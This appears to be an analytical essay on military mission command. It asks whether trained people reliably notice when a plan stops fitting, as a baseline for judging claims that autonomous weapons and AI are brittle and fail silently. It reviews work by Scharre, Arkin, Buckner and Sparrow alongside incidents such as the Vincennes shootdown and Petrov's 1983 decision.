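# Do trained people notice when a plan no longer fits? The human baseline for judging brittle machines

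## Acting on a commander's purpose when the plan stops fitting

In mission command, military commanders tell their subordinates what an operation is for and let them choose the means, and change them if events require it. The idea comes from the nineteenth-century Prussian army. Its chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, thought that no plan holds with any certainty beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force, so officers on the spot had to make the tactical decisions. The German drill regulations of 1888 made this official practice under the name *Auftragstaktik*, literally "mission tactics". The U.S. Army's manual on command, *ADP 6-0* (2019), defines mission command as the approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation".

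The manual gives an example from the American Civil War. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant wrote to William Sherman, asking him to break up the Confederate army facing him and get as far into the enemy's country as he could. Grant did not propose a plan of campaign, but wrote that he would "leave you free to execute it in your own way". Sherman showed that he had grasped the purpose when he replied that he would keep his opponent too busy to send troops against Grant.

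The main argument for letting officers act on a commander's purpose is that nobody at headquarters knows enough to make every important decision in a battle, or could keep up with the number of them. When a road turns out to be impassable, a unit runs out of fuel, or the enemy does something unexpected, the officer there usually sees it first.

The subordinate relies on the commander's intent, a short statement of the purpose and the desired end state. The US Army's 1993 operations manual said that intent should focus subordinates on what they must achieve "even when the plan and concept no longer apply". While the plan holds, intent has almost no effect on choices, because a lieutenant can reach the goal by following the order without asking why anyone wanted it. The purpose starts to guide choices only in a misfit, a situation in which following the plan, or the current reading of events,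 no longer serves the purpose. The subordinate must then apply the statement to circumstances the commander did not foresee.

The U.S. Army requires subordinates to exercise "disciplined initiative". They follow the plan "until they realize" that it no longer suits the situation, then adjust and report when they can. The definition assumes that they will notice the mismatch. If the plan no longer fits and they cannot reach the commander, they must depart from their orders. If they are unsure whether to ask first or seize a fleeting chance, they should act, as long as they stay within the commander's intent.

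In *The Trouble with Mission Command*, Hill and Niemi (2017), who teach officers, separated situational awareness (knowing what is happening) from situational understanding (knowing why it is happening and what to do about it). They called understanding "the rarest of all command characteristics" and thought that most officers muddle through. They relied on examples of famous generals and on general experience, and did not measure how often officers have this understanding, so their remark challenges the doctrine of mission command more than it provides evidence against it.

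### Orders to machines, and the missing radio link

Armed forces now want to give machines similar orders. In January 2026 the Pentagon offered up to $100 million for software that would let troops direct groups of drones in plain language. According to Defense One (2026), the general in charge of the effort wanted people to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" instead of clicking through menus. That is close to a mission order. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, went further, saying that a soldier could express the commander's intent to an autonomous swarm, as long as the algorithm and the soldier shared a set of reference points. The software might return an estimate of the chance that the mission can be carried out. Such an estimate helps before the swarm sets off, but not when a misfit appears an hour later.

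While the radio works, a human operator can watch for signs that the plan no longer fits and send new instructions. Jamming can prevent this. A Pentagon solicitation described by DefenseScoop (2026) asks for swarms that can navigate and communicate without GPS and under electronic attack, with "minimal operator intervention" but still under "meaningful human command". Engineers may well keep some links working. Where links fail, the swarm is like a unit cut off from higher headquarters, the situation for which Hill and Niemi thought mission command appropriate. A designer could program every drone to turn back when it loses contact, but then an enemy could send them all home by jamming their links. Without such a rule, the onboard software must decide whether the plan still fits.

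### Brittleness and silent failure

The usual objection to leaving that to software is that software is brittle, meaning it performs well in the conditions it was built or trained for and fails sharply outside them. For example, a target-recognition program trained on pictures of tanks in open desert may do very well in the desert and badly in a snowy forest, where nets and branches hide half of each vehicle. If its accuracy instead fell gradually as the snow got deeper, it would be less of a worry.

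Silent failure is a separate defect from brittleness. A person or machine fails silently when they make an error without noticing or signaling it, so that confidence stays high. If the desert-trained program gives a low confidence score to everything in the forest, the failure is visible, and someone can step in or the drone can hold its fire. If it labels a snow-covered ambulance a tank with 97 percent confidence, nothing in the output warns anyone. A brittle system that signals its failures is a nuisance, but the objection is really about brittle systems that fail silently.

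The definition of silent failure can apply to people as well as machines. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Fogarty (1988) concluded in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* that the captain and the key operators "sincerely believed that they were engaging a hostile aircraft".

### Four steps at a bridge

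To respond sensibly when a plan stops fitting, a subordinate has to notice a sign that contradicts it, recognize from that sign that the plan no longer fits, change the action, and tell others.

Suppose a company of a hundred soldiers has orders to hold a bridge until evening. The commander's intent is to keep the enemy out of the town behind it. At midday the enemy's column crosses the river at a ford six kilometres upstream and heads for the town. The company's radio is jammed. The company still holds the bridge, but this no longer protects the town.

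The captain may never perceive the sign. She has posted every lookout on the road to the bridge, so nobody hears the engines upstream. Her judgement is not at fault, because the information never reached her. She needs a patrol at the ford rather than a course in decision making.

A lookout might instead hear the engines and report them, but the captain misreads the report, taking them for a friendly supply column or a feint meant to lure her off the bridge. More lookouts would only give her more reports to misread. She needs a deputy who will argue for the other reading, or practice on many cases of bypassed positions so that she recognises the pattern.

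A captain can recognize that the enemy has gone around her position and still stay there, because her orders are to hold, her soldiers have dug in, and leaving on her own authority might end her career. Better sensors and lessons in recognition don't address these reasons for staying. A superior who has shown that he will stand by her might help, which is why the U.S. Army wants commanders to accept good-faith mistakes in training, before the unit goes into combat. It would also help to write a trigger into the order, such as falling back to the town if the enemy crosses at the ford.

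Finally, she may make a good decision, to march off and block the road to the town, but tell nobody. The battalion next to her then sends its trucks across the bridge, believing it is in friendly hands, and the artillery sees an unknown column on the town road. A runner or an agreed flare signal would have prevented both problems. Under American doctrine, subordinates should consider before they act whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation.

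If headquarters learns the next morning that the company is at the bridge and the enemy is in the town, it cannot tell from that result whether the company failed to perceive, to read or to act on the situation. A review that records only the result therefore cannot show which remedy to pay for. Orasanu and Martin (1998), in *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, found the same difficulty with airline crews. They warned that outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of a decision, because a crew can decide badly and be lucky, or decide well and still be overwhelmed by events. They classified errors by process instead, separating crews who misunderstood the situation from those who understood it but chose the wrong action.

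The opposite mistake is a false alarm, which means abandoning or questioning a plan that still fits. A captain who leaves the bridge at the first sound of an engine opens the town to a column that was coming over the bridge after all. Anything that makes her quicker to decide that the plan no longer fits is likely to cause more false alarms.

The four steps also apply to a swarm guarding the same bridge. Its cameras may point the wrong way, or its classifier may label the column civilian traffic. It may label everything correctly but have no rule that lets it leave its assigned area, or it may move without transmitting anything. The solicitation that DefenseScoop described includes requests for "in-field learning" that adjusts confidence thresholds and classification types during a mission, and for behaviour that adapts to feedback from the surroundings. The first concerns how the swarm interprets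 a sign and the second concerns how it acts, but neither would help if it had no camera on the ford.

### Three names for human error

Psychologists and accident investigators have several names for what goes wrong in people when a plan stops fitting. Three recur in the evidence, and they have different meanings.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, weigh or read evidence so that it supports what one already believes. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, stressed that it is unwitting, so a lawyer who builds a one-sided case on purpose does not show it. The bias affects both where people look and how much weight they give to what they find. A well-known experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason isolates its effect on where people look. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triplets. Many guessed "successive even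 numbers" and tried only triplets that fit. If the rule is merely that the numbers increase, every such trial gets a yes, and the guess survives. The captain who sends patrols only down the bridge road is doing much the same.

A captain can misjudge evidence by asking only whether it is what she expected. Nickerson explained that an observation supports or weakens a belief only to the extent that it is more or less likely if the belief is true than if it is false. Suppose the captain gives odds of 4 to 1 that the enemy will come by the bridge and has not gone round. The bridge road is quiet. If the chance of a quiet road is 0.8 when the enemy is still on its way to the bridge and 0.95 when it has gone round, the ratio is 0.84, and her odds should fall to about 3.4 to 1. But if she asks only whether she expected a quiet road, the answer is yes, and she grows more confident. She then hears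 of engines upstream. Suppose the chance of that report is 0.1 if the enemy is coming by the bridge and 0.7 if it has gone round. Treated as independent of the quiet road, the report divides her odds by seven, to roughly 1 to 2, and she should now think the enemy has probably bypassed her.

Scenario fulfillment is a narrower concept, the Vincennes investigators' term for unconsciously distorting data to fit an expected course of events. Fogarty, drawing on the advice of navy medical staff, wrote that one member of the crew appeared to have done this "in an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". The error lies in interpreting evidence that has already arrived, so better sensors would not have fixed it. At the bridge, the lookout reports vehicles heading for the town, but the captain, who has been waiting all day for an attack, understands that they are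 heading for her.

Plan continuation error means carrying on with a plan after conditions have made it unsafe or pointless, whether or not anyone noticed the change. The term describes what people did, but the cause may lie earlier. Orasanu and Martin suggested several causes for airline crews, including ambiguous signs, which make the situation easy to misread, and a conflict between safety and arriving on time, which can keep a crew to its plan even when it reads the situation correctly. Noticing bad weather is not enough to prevent the error. In *Pressing the Approach*, Berman and Dismukes (2006) described Flight 1420, an airliner whose pilots knew from the outset that thunderstorms could affect their approach to Little Rock. They saw lightning before they began the approach, and continued anyway. A single accident can involve all three errors: a biased search, a distorted report and a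 plan that nobody dropped.

### Which subordinate?

People who object that machines are brittle usually compare them with a trained officer who notices that the plan no longer fits and changes it. The army's definition describes the same officer, who follows the plan until realizing that it no longer suits. The army has good reason to set out this duty, since soldiers need to know what to aim at, but the definition isn't based on a count of how often officers fulfil it.

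Suppose tests showed that a swarm would stay at the bypassed bridge in four cases out of ten. That would be a reason to prefer captains only if they stayed in fewer than four when given the same signs, and did not leave more bridges that they should have held than the swarm did. If captains stayed in five, the swarm's brittleness would be real but would give no reason to prefer captains on this count. The swarm would fall short of the ideal subordinate, but so would most companies. So it matters a good deal whether the brittleness objection compares machines with the subordinates that armies actually have or with those the manual describes.

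## The objection: people adapt to the unexpected and machines do not

The brittleness objection rests on a claim about machines and a claim about people, and Scharre (2015) made both in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*. He called machine intelligence "brittle", even where a program can beat people at a narrow task such as chess. Human intelligence, he wrote, is "very robust to changes in the environment" and can handle ambiguity. Scharre had served as an infantryman in Iraq and Afghanistan, and when he wrote this he worked at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

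Scharre (2016) developed the argument at length in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. Machines do exactly what they are programmed to do, which makes them dependable as long as their instructions suit the situation. Unlike people, they "lack the ability to step outside their instructions" and use common sense. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. The engineers knew the date line existed, but their tests had not revealed what the software would do there.

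The F-22 pilots at least knew that something was wrong. Scharre also described a failure that gave no warning, in an experiment on neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following written rules. Researchers gave the networks images that look to people like static or wavy lines, and the networks classified them as animals and other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence.

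### Why command may need a different kind of reasoning

The international relations scholars Hunter and Bowen argued in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023) that engineers can't fix brittleness by filling gaps in the instructions or the training examples. In their view, command needs abduction, which means reasoning from puzzling facts to the explanation that best accounts for them. Machine learning relies on induction, which means generalizing from past cases. They held that neither kind of reasoning can replace the other, so more data and computing power will not solve the problem.

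Suppose a battalion has orders to attack an enemy trench tomorrow. On each of the last thirty days, smoke and radio traffic from the trench meant that enemy soldiers were in it. Today there is smoke and radio traffic again. By induction, the trench is occupied and the attack should go ahead.

A lieutenant on watch sees crows settling on the enemy's parapet. She also learns that the enemy's radio messages have repeated every eleven minutes since morning, and that no ration truck has come for two days. These signs would be unlikely if the trench were full of soldiers, but they would make sense if the enemy had slipped away and left fires and a recording behind. The attack would then hit an empty trench while the enemy was elsewhere, perhaps moving around the battalion's flank. Nothing like this happened in the previous thirty days, so no one could have inferred it from a tally of those days.

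Her conclusion is still a guess. The crows may have come for scraps, and the truck may have broken down. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) quotes the Duke of Wellington, who called the business of war "guessing what was at the other side of the hill".

Abduction involves coming up with possible explanations and choosing between them. Once the explanations are listed, choosing can be a matter of arithmetic, like the captain's odds at the bridge, and a fairly simple program could do it. Coming up with an explanation that nobody has listed, such as the decoy, is much harder for a machine, and Hunter and Bowen's argument is strongest for this task.

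### The argument in premises

Taken together, these authors supply the materials for a strong argument:

1. War regularly produces situations that nobody planned or trained for.
2. To serve the commander's intent in such a situation, a subordinate has to notice that the plan no longer fits, work out what is happening and choose a new action.
3. Trained people do this often enough for commanders to depend on it. (This is the premise about people.)
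4. Machines cannot do it, because they only follow instructions or generalize from past data.
5. Commanders should therefore give this latitude to trained people and withhold it from machines.

If machines could never recognize an empty trench, even officers who rarely did would be an improvement, provided they raised few false alarms. If the claim is only that machines often fail to recognize one, the argument depends more on how well people do.

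Abduction alone does not establish that claim, because people can reason abductively and still settle on a bad explanation. The crew of the Vincennes, for example, wrongly concluded that the airliner on their screens was an attacking fighter.

### The evidence about people

Scharre's 2015 article offers no evidence that people are robust to change. It says Americans are "horrible drivers" who kill more than 30,000 people a year, though he thought a human driver would still do better than a self-driving car in some novel situations. His 2016 study offers some evidence, including two stories in which people adapted well.

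The first is about Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who was on duty in September 1983 when an automated warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Soviet doctrine required him to report the attack. Petrov thought that a first strike with only five missiles made no sense and that the new computer system was probably at fault, so he reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as launches. This is a good example of abduction, and of all four steps at the bridge, because he noticed the odd number, recognized what it meant, departed from the procedure and told his superiors.

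Petrov correctly rejected his instruments' data because it did not match his idea of what a nuclear attack would look like. The crew member on the Vincennes whom investigators suspected of scenario fulfillment also let an expectation override the data, and was wrong. Petrov's case shows that a person can overrule a faulty machine for good reasons, but not that people who overrule their instruments are usually right.

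Scharre's other example comes from the air war over Kosovo in April 1999. An American crew launched a missile at coordinates where headquarters believed there was a Serbian radar, and an officer in the aircraft steered it using a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact the picture became clearer, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left the officer steered the missile into an empty field. The recording later showed an unmistakable church and nothing anyone could positively identify as a radar. The crew noticed the misfit and changed the action within about nine seconds, but they had an unusually plain sign to go on.

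The same study also describes cases in which people did not adapt. In 2009 the pilots of Air France Flight 447 recognized after only eleven seconds that they had lost their airspeed readings. The aircraft was flying normally at that point, but they then misread its behaviour until it crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. In Iraq in 2003, an operator of the Patriot air defence system accepted the computer's identification of a British Tornado jet as a missile and authorized the shot that killed the jet's crew. Scharre reasonably blamed part of this on confusing or badly designed machinery, but officers in future wars will have confusing machinery too.

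Scharre acknowledged that people are "far from perfect in war" and that their mistakes kill civilians and friendly troops. He also thought that people lose much of their ability to adapt when one failure quickly sets off the next. His case against fully autonomous weapons rests partly on human flexibility and partly on the worry that many identical weapons could fail together. But his evidence that people adapt is a few incidents he chose as illustrations, so we can't calculate from them how often trained people notice that a plan no longer fits.

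Hunter and Bowen's evidence has a similar gap. On machines, they draw heavily on *The Myth of AI*, a book by Erik Larson that they credit with inspiring their paper. They also repeat a concern that a program that beat a human F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight was fooled by a simpler threat after it had become used to complex ones. On people, they cite Clausewitz, Wellington, the swordsman Miyamoto Musashi and the campaigns of Napoleon. These are good sources on what a great commander does but poor evidence about the average captain, to whom mission command gives latitude.

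Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, applied the objection to mission command. He argued that war is too novel and uncertain for "inductive machine logic", so the initiative, flexibility and creativity of tactical leaders remain critical. He based much of this on John Boyd, an American military theorist who described decisions as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Orientation is the background of culture and experience that gives an observation its meaning, and Johnson thought machines lack it. But Boyd also wrote that "orientation shapes the way we observe". An officer's experience may help her see that crows on a parapet matter, or it may lead her to see an attack because she has been expecting one. Boyd's theory allows for both and does not indicate which is more common.

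### What still holds for general-purpose models

Scharre made exceptions for future technology. In 2015 he wrote that machines would have these limits "barring major advances" in methods such as neural networks. In a footnote to the 2016 study, he wrote that artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's, could in theory "consider the broader context and adapt to novel situations", though he thought it might bring more serious dangers. Hunter and Bowen set the possibility aside, saying in a note that general AI exists only in science fiction and that, according to Larson, no known research could lead to it.

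The general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026 are neural networks that resulted from major advances. People can disagree about whether they count as general intelligence, but their builders did not program them for one task, and anyone can give them a new one in ordinary language. If the lieutenant typed in what she had learned about the crows, the repeated messages and the missing truck, such a model could suggest that the enemy had left a decoy, even if nobody had programmed it for trenches. So the claim that machines cannot step outside a programmed task is no longer true of machines in general.

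A defender of Hunter and Bowen could reply that this is still induction, because the model has read about decoys and is repeating a pattern. It probably has read about them, since Sun Tzu wrote in *The Art of War* that a place where birds gather is unoccupied. But the lieutenant may have learned about crows from the same book, and if learning from earlier accounts disqualifies the model, it should disqualify her too. How engineers train a model also doesn't settle what it can do with new facts. That has to be tested, and a fair test would need cases unfamiliar to both the officer and the machine.

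The example also makes the task easy for the model, because the lieutenant had already noticed the crows and thought them worth typing in. A drone over the trench would have to pick them out of hours of video without anyone telling it that birds mattered. Even a model that is very good at explaining puzzling reports may fail to detect something unusual that no one has reported.

The original objection still fits many simpler weapons. The Harpy, one of Scharre's examples, can fly over a wide area for more than two and a half hours, searching for radars and crashing into one when it finds it. It cannot consider whether destroying that radar still serves the commander's purpose. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, warned that a criticism of one kind of military AI will not always apply to another, and they wanted people to name the system they mean. That is good advice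 for this objection, because a swarm might carry a small image classifier, a large general-purpose model or both, and evidence that one of them is brittle may reveal little about the other.

### Newer versions of the objection

Wilcox and Metcalf applied the abduction argument to generative AI. They wrote that command decisions require abduction and that generative models can't do it because of their design. They also made a stronger claim about people than Scharre did, describing mission command as an "anti-fragile" human system that thrives in the real conditions of war. Their evidence comes mainly from two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. Both used Donovan, a Scale AI system that the War College team ran with GPT-4o, a model released in 2024.

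In one exercise, army strategists on a basic course had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. The students left Taiwan out of their proposals, and Donovan did not bring it up. Wilcox and Metcalf took this as a failure of abduction, because neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan. But a possible conflict over Taiwan is not a new idea, and the text on which such models train covers it. Both Donovan and the students failed to see that a familiar subject was relevant. The lead facilitator did notice, and remarked that student proposals had been leaving out Taiwan ever since it faded from the news. The facilitator was generalizing from past cases, which is induction.

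The other exercise was a wargame set in the Pacific. Donovan proposed a plan that ignored limits on resources, and the trained players took thirty minutes to realize that it would not work. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf rightly call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential", but this limited evidence counts against the premise about people as well as the one about machines.

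Other recent authors make a more modest claim about machines. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists poor performance in unfamiliar environments as one of several risks that should trigger closer oversight. Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* (2025), an earlier article by Wilcox and William Barry, calls on the army to invest in hybrids of generative AI and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. If such a hybrid could remove the weakness, the weakness is specific to one type of machine. An article in War on the Rocks reverses the objection, predicting that advanced AI will form "judgments of exceptional creativity and effectiveness" beyond human ability in some complex fields.

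Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a similar change in a February 2026 statement about its dealings with the Pentagon. It said that today's most advanced AI is not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that it had offered to work on improving this. That treats the fault as something engineers might fix. The claim about people has hardly changed since 2015. The statement says such weapons cannot be relied on for "the critical judgment that our highly trained, professional troops exhibit every day". It gives no evidence for this, and troops' everyday judgment may not be a good guide to how they act in the rare cases when a plan stops making sense.

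*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a Pentagon institute in Hawaii, does raise doubts about the human side. It points out that human decision-making under stress "has always been opaque", shaped by fear, memory, time pressure and incomplete information. It focuses on how to establish responsibility after something has gone wrong, and suggests that a machine's records could make that easier. It does not address how often people under that kind of stress realize they have misread the situation.

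## The reply: real subordinates also fail without knowing it

Doubts about human judgement under stress can be used to argue for machines. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin gave six reasons why future robots might follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. Among them, a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain. Engineers may give it sensors better than human senses, and they can design it without fear or anger. It can combine reports from many sources faster than a person can. If it works alongside soldiers, it can also record any crimes they commit.

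The remaining reason, fourth on Arkin's list, is that a robot could avoid scenario fulfillment, a failing he described as a form of "premature cognitive closure". He gave the example of the USS Vincennes, citing a 1991 chapter on rules of engagement by the political scientist Scott Sagan.

Arkin wrote that robots "need not be vulnerable" to scenario fulfillment, which is a claim about what engineers could build. He cited no test in which a robot and a crew received the same contradictory evidence, and he thought it "too early to tell" whether his project would succeed. He repeated the claim three years later in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, where he also mentioned a prototype that his laboratory had tried in simulation and described this work as "baby-steps". Arkin (2015) still claims that avoiding scenario fulfillment "is possible".

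The claim is plausible. A program that updates odds like those of the captain at the bridge would give a report of engines upstream the same weight after a long, tense day as at dawn. But designers can also build in something very like scenario fulfillment, which then happens without fear or fatigue. Programs that track aircraft commonly predict where an aircraft will be next and discard readings far from the prediction, since many such readings are noise. Suppose a tracker shows an aircraft descending and predicts an altitude of 7,000 feet, give or take 900. The aircraft is really climbing, and the radar returns 8,500 feet. The tracker discards the reading, predicts a lower altitude next, and discards the next reading too. Unless a designer has made the program treat a run of discarded readings as a warning, the display will keep showing a descent.

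Arkin's evidence about people mostly concerns misconduct. He relied on a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office of soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq. About 10 percent reported mistreating noncombatants, and only 47 percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. These figures don't measure how often people notice that they have misread a situation. A more relevant finding is that 28 percent of the soldiers and 31 percent of the marines had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond. But they were aware of their uncertainty, so they were not failing silently. Arkin's only example of silent failure was the Vincennes.

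Arkin also limited his proposal. In 2015 he wanted robots only for specialized missions, such as clearing rooms or guarding a perimeter, where "bounded morality" would be enough. He defined this as keeping to moral standards within the situations that a system has been designed for. Soldiers would work alongside the robots and be able to override them. Some plans stop fitting in situations that a designer can foresee, such as an airliner flying near a warship, and Arkin's argument is strong in those cases. But many plans stop fitting because of something nobody foresaw, and he did not claim that robots would do better in those cases.

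### An inflated picture of people

Arkin compared robots with soldiers as they actually behave. People tend instead to compare machines with an exaggerated idea of how well humans perform. The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, called this tendency "anthropofabulation". It also includes the assumption that only humanlike ways of doing something count as intelligent. Buckner traced the exaggeration to introspection and cultural tradition. When we look inward, we seem to weigh the facts calmly and to know our own reasons, but a good deal of psychology casts doubt on both impressions.

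Buckner first used the term for comparisons with animals. In some studies, a child sat on a familiar adult's lap and interacted with another human, while a chimpanzee faced a stranger of a different species through Plexiglas. Researchers who assumed that children didn't need such help overlooked the difference. A military equivalent would be to compare a rested captain who has a clear view of the ford with a drone whose camera points the other way.

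Some of his evidence involves silent failure in ordinary people. In experiments on "choice blindness", researchers ask people to choose between options, distract them, and then hand them an option they did not choose. When asked why they chose it, most people readily give reasons, often without noticing the switch. Little depends on the choice in these experiments, and someone who misses the switch might still notice an enemy column. But the experiments show that people can miss a mismatch and then explain it away fluently, even without the stress of combat.

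In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) asked when a difference in behaviour reveals a difference in underlying ability. He distinguished competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float, which suggests that they expect things to fall and merely lack control of their hands. Firestone proposed that researchers comparing people with machines can separate the two by giving a machine human limits, giving people a machine's limits, or adapting the task to each.

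In the experiment Scharre cited, networks labelled static as familiar objects with high confidence. Firestone and a colleague gave people a similar limit by showing them images of this kind and making them choose from labels available to the networks. People chose the network's label more often than chance would predict. The networks had no way to label a picture as showing nothing, so a confident "crossword puzzle" meant only that this label fitted best.

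This makes the error less strange, but it is just as dangerous in a weapon. If a drone has to classify every shape in the snow as a tank, a truck or a supply dump, it will sometimes attack something that is none of these. The obvious remedy is to let it answer "none of these" and test how often it does so when it should.

Firestone was asking whether machines process information as people do, but armies need to know how a subordinate will perform in practice. A captain with the competence to recognize a bypassed position can still miss it after two nights without sleep, and lose the town. Firestone also did not assume that every difference between people and machines would disappear under fair conditions. He described a study in which nine image-recognition networks stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. On one such problem, people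 needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. The study dates from 2018 and used simple feedforward networks, so it is poor evidence about current models, but it does show that machines can do worse than people even on a fair test.

Firestone warned that people who scoff at a machine's errors may be "imagining humans at our best". The brittleness objection assumes that commanders can depend on trained people to notice when a plan no longer fits. Firestone's warning applies to that assumption but doesn't show that it is false. Buckner said he would not address whether networks transfer poorly to radically different tasks or images, which he considered an open empirical question. Military writers mostly mean this kind of poor transfer when they call a machine brittle. Buckner also accepted that there may be good reasons to demand more of machines than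 of people.

### The double-standard argument

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) objected to the demand that algorithms reveal their inner workings before anyone relies on them. They thought this set an "unrealistically high standard", perhaps because people overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A loan officer, for example, may favour a well-dressed applicant within seconds and afterwards cite income and credit history in good faith. Zerilli and colleagues still supported a right to an explanation, but they wanted algorithms' decisions explained with reasons, as people explain theirs to one another, rather than with an account of a network's internal machinery.

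Their argument concerns how well a decision maker can explain a decision, not how often the decision is wrong. A bank could explain every refusal clearly and still refuse the wrong people. But the argument does weaken one supposed advantage of the human subordinate, that a commander can ask her afterwards why she stayed at the bridge, because the answer she gives may be a reconstruction.

A similar argument about silent failure would run as follows:

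1. Machines fail silently no more than people do.
2. If that is so, silent failure is no reason to trust machines less than people.
3. Therefore silent failure is no reason to trust machines less than people.

Only measurement can settle the first premise. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejected the second premise's counterpart in the argument about transparency, because two decision makers can be equally opaque while one hides something more dangerous. Hill thought that the hidden processes behind human decisions are fairly stable, uniform and safe, because people evolved slowly and in similar environments, whereas AI systems have varied data and goals and change quickly. If new kinds of people appeared as fast and were as varied, Hill wrote, we should not entrust our decisions to them either, so the higher standard for AI is not a prejudice in favour of humans.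 Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defended a double standard for two kinds of situation.

Hill's point applies to the bridge example. When a captain takes the enemy's engines for a supply column, other officers recognize the mistake, and instructors can train people to avoid it. A program might make the same mistake because of a pattern in the river mist that nobody would think to check. Even if the program failed only as often as the captain, its failures could be harder to predict and guard against. But Hill offered no measurements, and "safe" overstates the quality of human judgement in war, so that part of the argument may itself be anthropofabulation.

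### What human failure proves

Silent failure alone is not a reason to refuse to delegate to a machine, though many people argue that it is. Human captains also fail without knowing it, so the same argument would rule out delegating to any captain. An objector has to argue that the machine's silent failures are more frequent or do more harm than a captain's.

Frequency and harm have to be considered together. Captains and swarms might each face the same hundred cases in which the plan no longer fits. If the captains miss 30 and lose an average of two lives each time, 60 people die. If the swarms also miss 30 but lose six lives each time, perhaps because they attack the wrong column instead of staying put, 180 people die, so the swarms do worse even though they fail equally often. If the swarms miss 40 and lose one life each time, they do better than the captains despite failing more often.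 False alarms need the same calculation. Arkin, Buckner, and Zerilli and colleagues don't provide these numbers. The Vincennes shows that a human silent failure can be terrible, but one case can't show how common such failures are.

Even if captains and swarms failed equally often to notice that a plan no longer fit, that would not show that the machines are good enough. If both missed half of these cases, a commander could reasonably give both less latitude. She could write more triggers into her orders, send runners when the radio fails, or forbid anyone to fire on a contact that only one source has identified. Someone who reads about the Vincennes may well conclude that cruisers need stricter rules about when to fire, but that conclusion doesn't support making a cruiser autonomous.

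Withholding latitude also carries risk, though. When jamming cuts off the company at the bridge, a standing order to stay put commits it to a decision the commander made that morning, with less information. In that case someone has to choose between a fallible captain, a fallible machine and a rigid order, so how they compare matters a great deal. It matters less for a ship or a drone that can safely wait for confirmation.

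In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow agreed with Arkin that soldiers often behave badly, but doubted that their record was the right standard. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't justify it by pointing out that others kill three. We can reasonably expect soldiers to obey the rules perfectly, even if they seldom do, because they are able and free to obey. Sparrow suggested that the standard might therefore be perfection when innocent lives are at stake. Fielding a weapon that will predictably break the rules is defensible only if the number of civilian deaths is all that matters.

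This is a good answer to Arkin's survey, since soldiers who kicked civilians could have refrained. It works less well against silent failure, because people can't simply choose to stop being sincerely mistaken. Investigators thought the key people aboard the Vincennes were sincere. Sparrow could blame whoever fields a weapon knowing that it sometimes misreads its surroundings, but the same question of blame arises for a commander who sends out a captain knowing how often captains misread theirs.

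Sparrow also considered the proposal that a robot should ask a human for instructions when it cannot resolve a situation. He objected that this would need a radio link and take time. More fundamentally, he argued that if we cannot trust a machine's ethical judgements, we cannot trust it to recognize when they are unreliable. If he is right, no machine with poor judgement could make its silent failures visible.

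Sparrow's principle is too strong as a general rule. A student can get half her exam answers wrong and still correctly mark which ones she guessed. Recognizing that a scene is unfamiliar is a different task from interpreting it, so a system could be bad at interpreting scenes but good at warning that one is unfamiliar. The principle would also count against people, since a captain with poor judgement would be equally unable to tell when she needed to send a runner for advice.

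He conceded that machines might be more reliable than people in some restricted settings. His examples included attacks on warships, tanks and aircraft within a defined area, where targets have distinctive signatures and there may be few civilians. But conditions in the area can change after the commander has defined it. If families who left after a warning start driving back, tests of the machine in an empty area are little help in predicting what it will do next.

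Sparrow objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he thought that using them shows disrespect for the humanity of the people they kill. This objection doesn't depend on error rates, so no comparison with the Vincennes can rebut it.

### Petrov and the Vincennes

Each side can win the comparison by choosing its examples. Arkin compared a robot that nobody had built with a real crew at its worst. Someone who prefers people to machines can instead compare Petrov's good judgement in 1983 with the faulty Soviet warning system.

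The two events together don't favour either side. Trusting the instruments could have been catastrophic in 1983, but it would have helped in 1988, when the ship's sensors showed the airliner climbing. Neither event shows what an autonomous weapon would have done in the crew's place. Even with a correct radar record of the climb, it would have had to conclude that the aircraft was an airliner.

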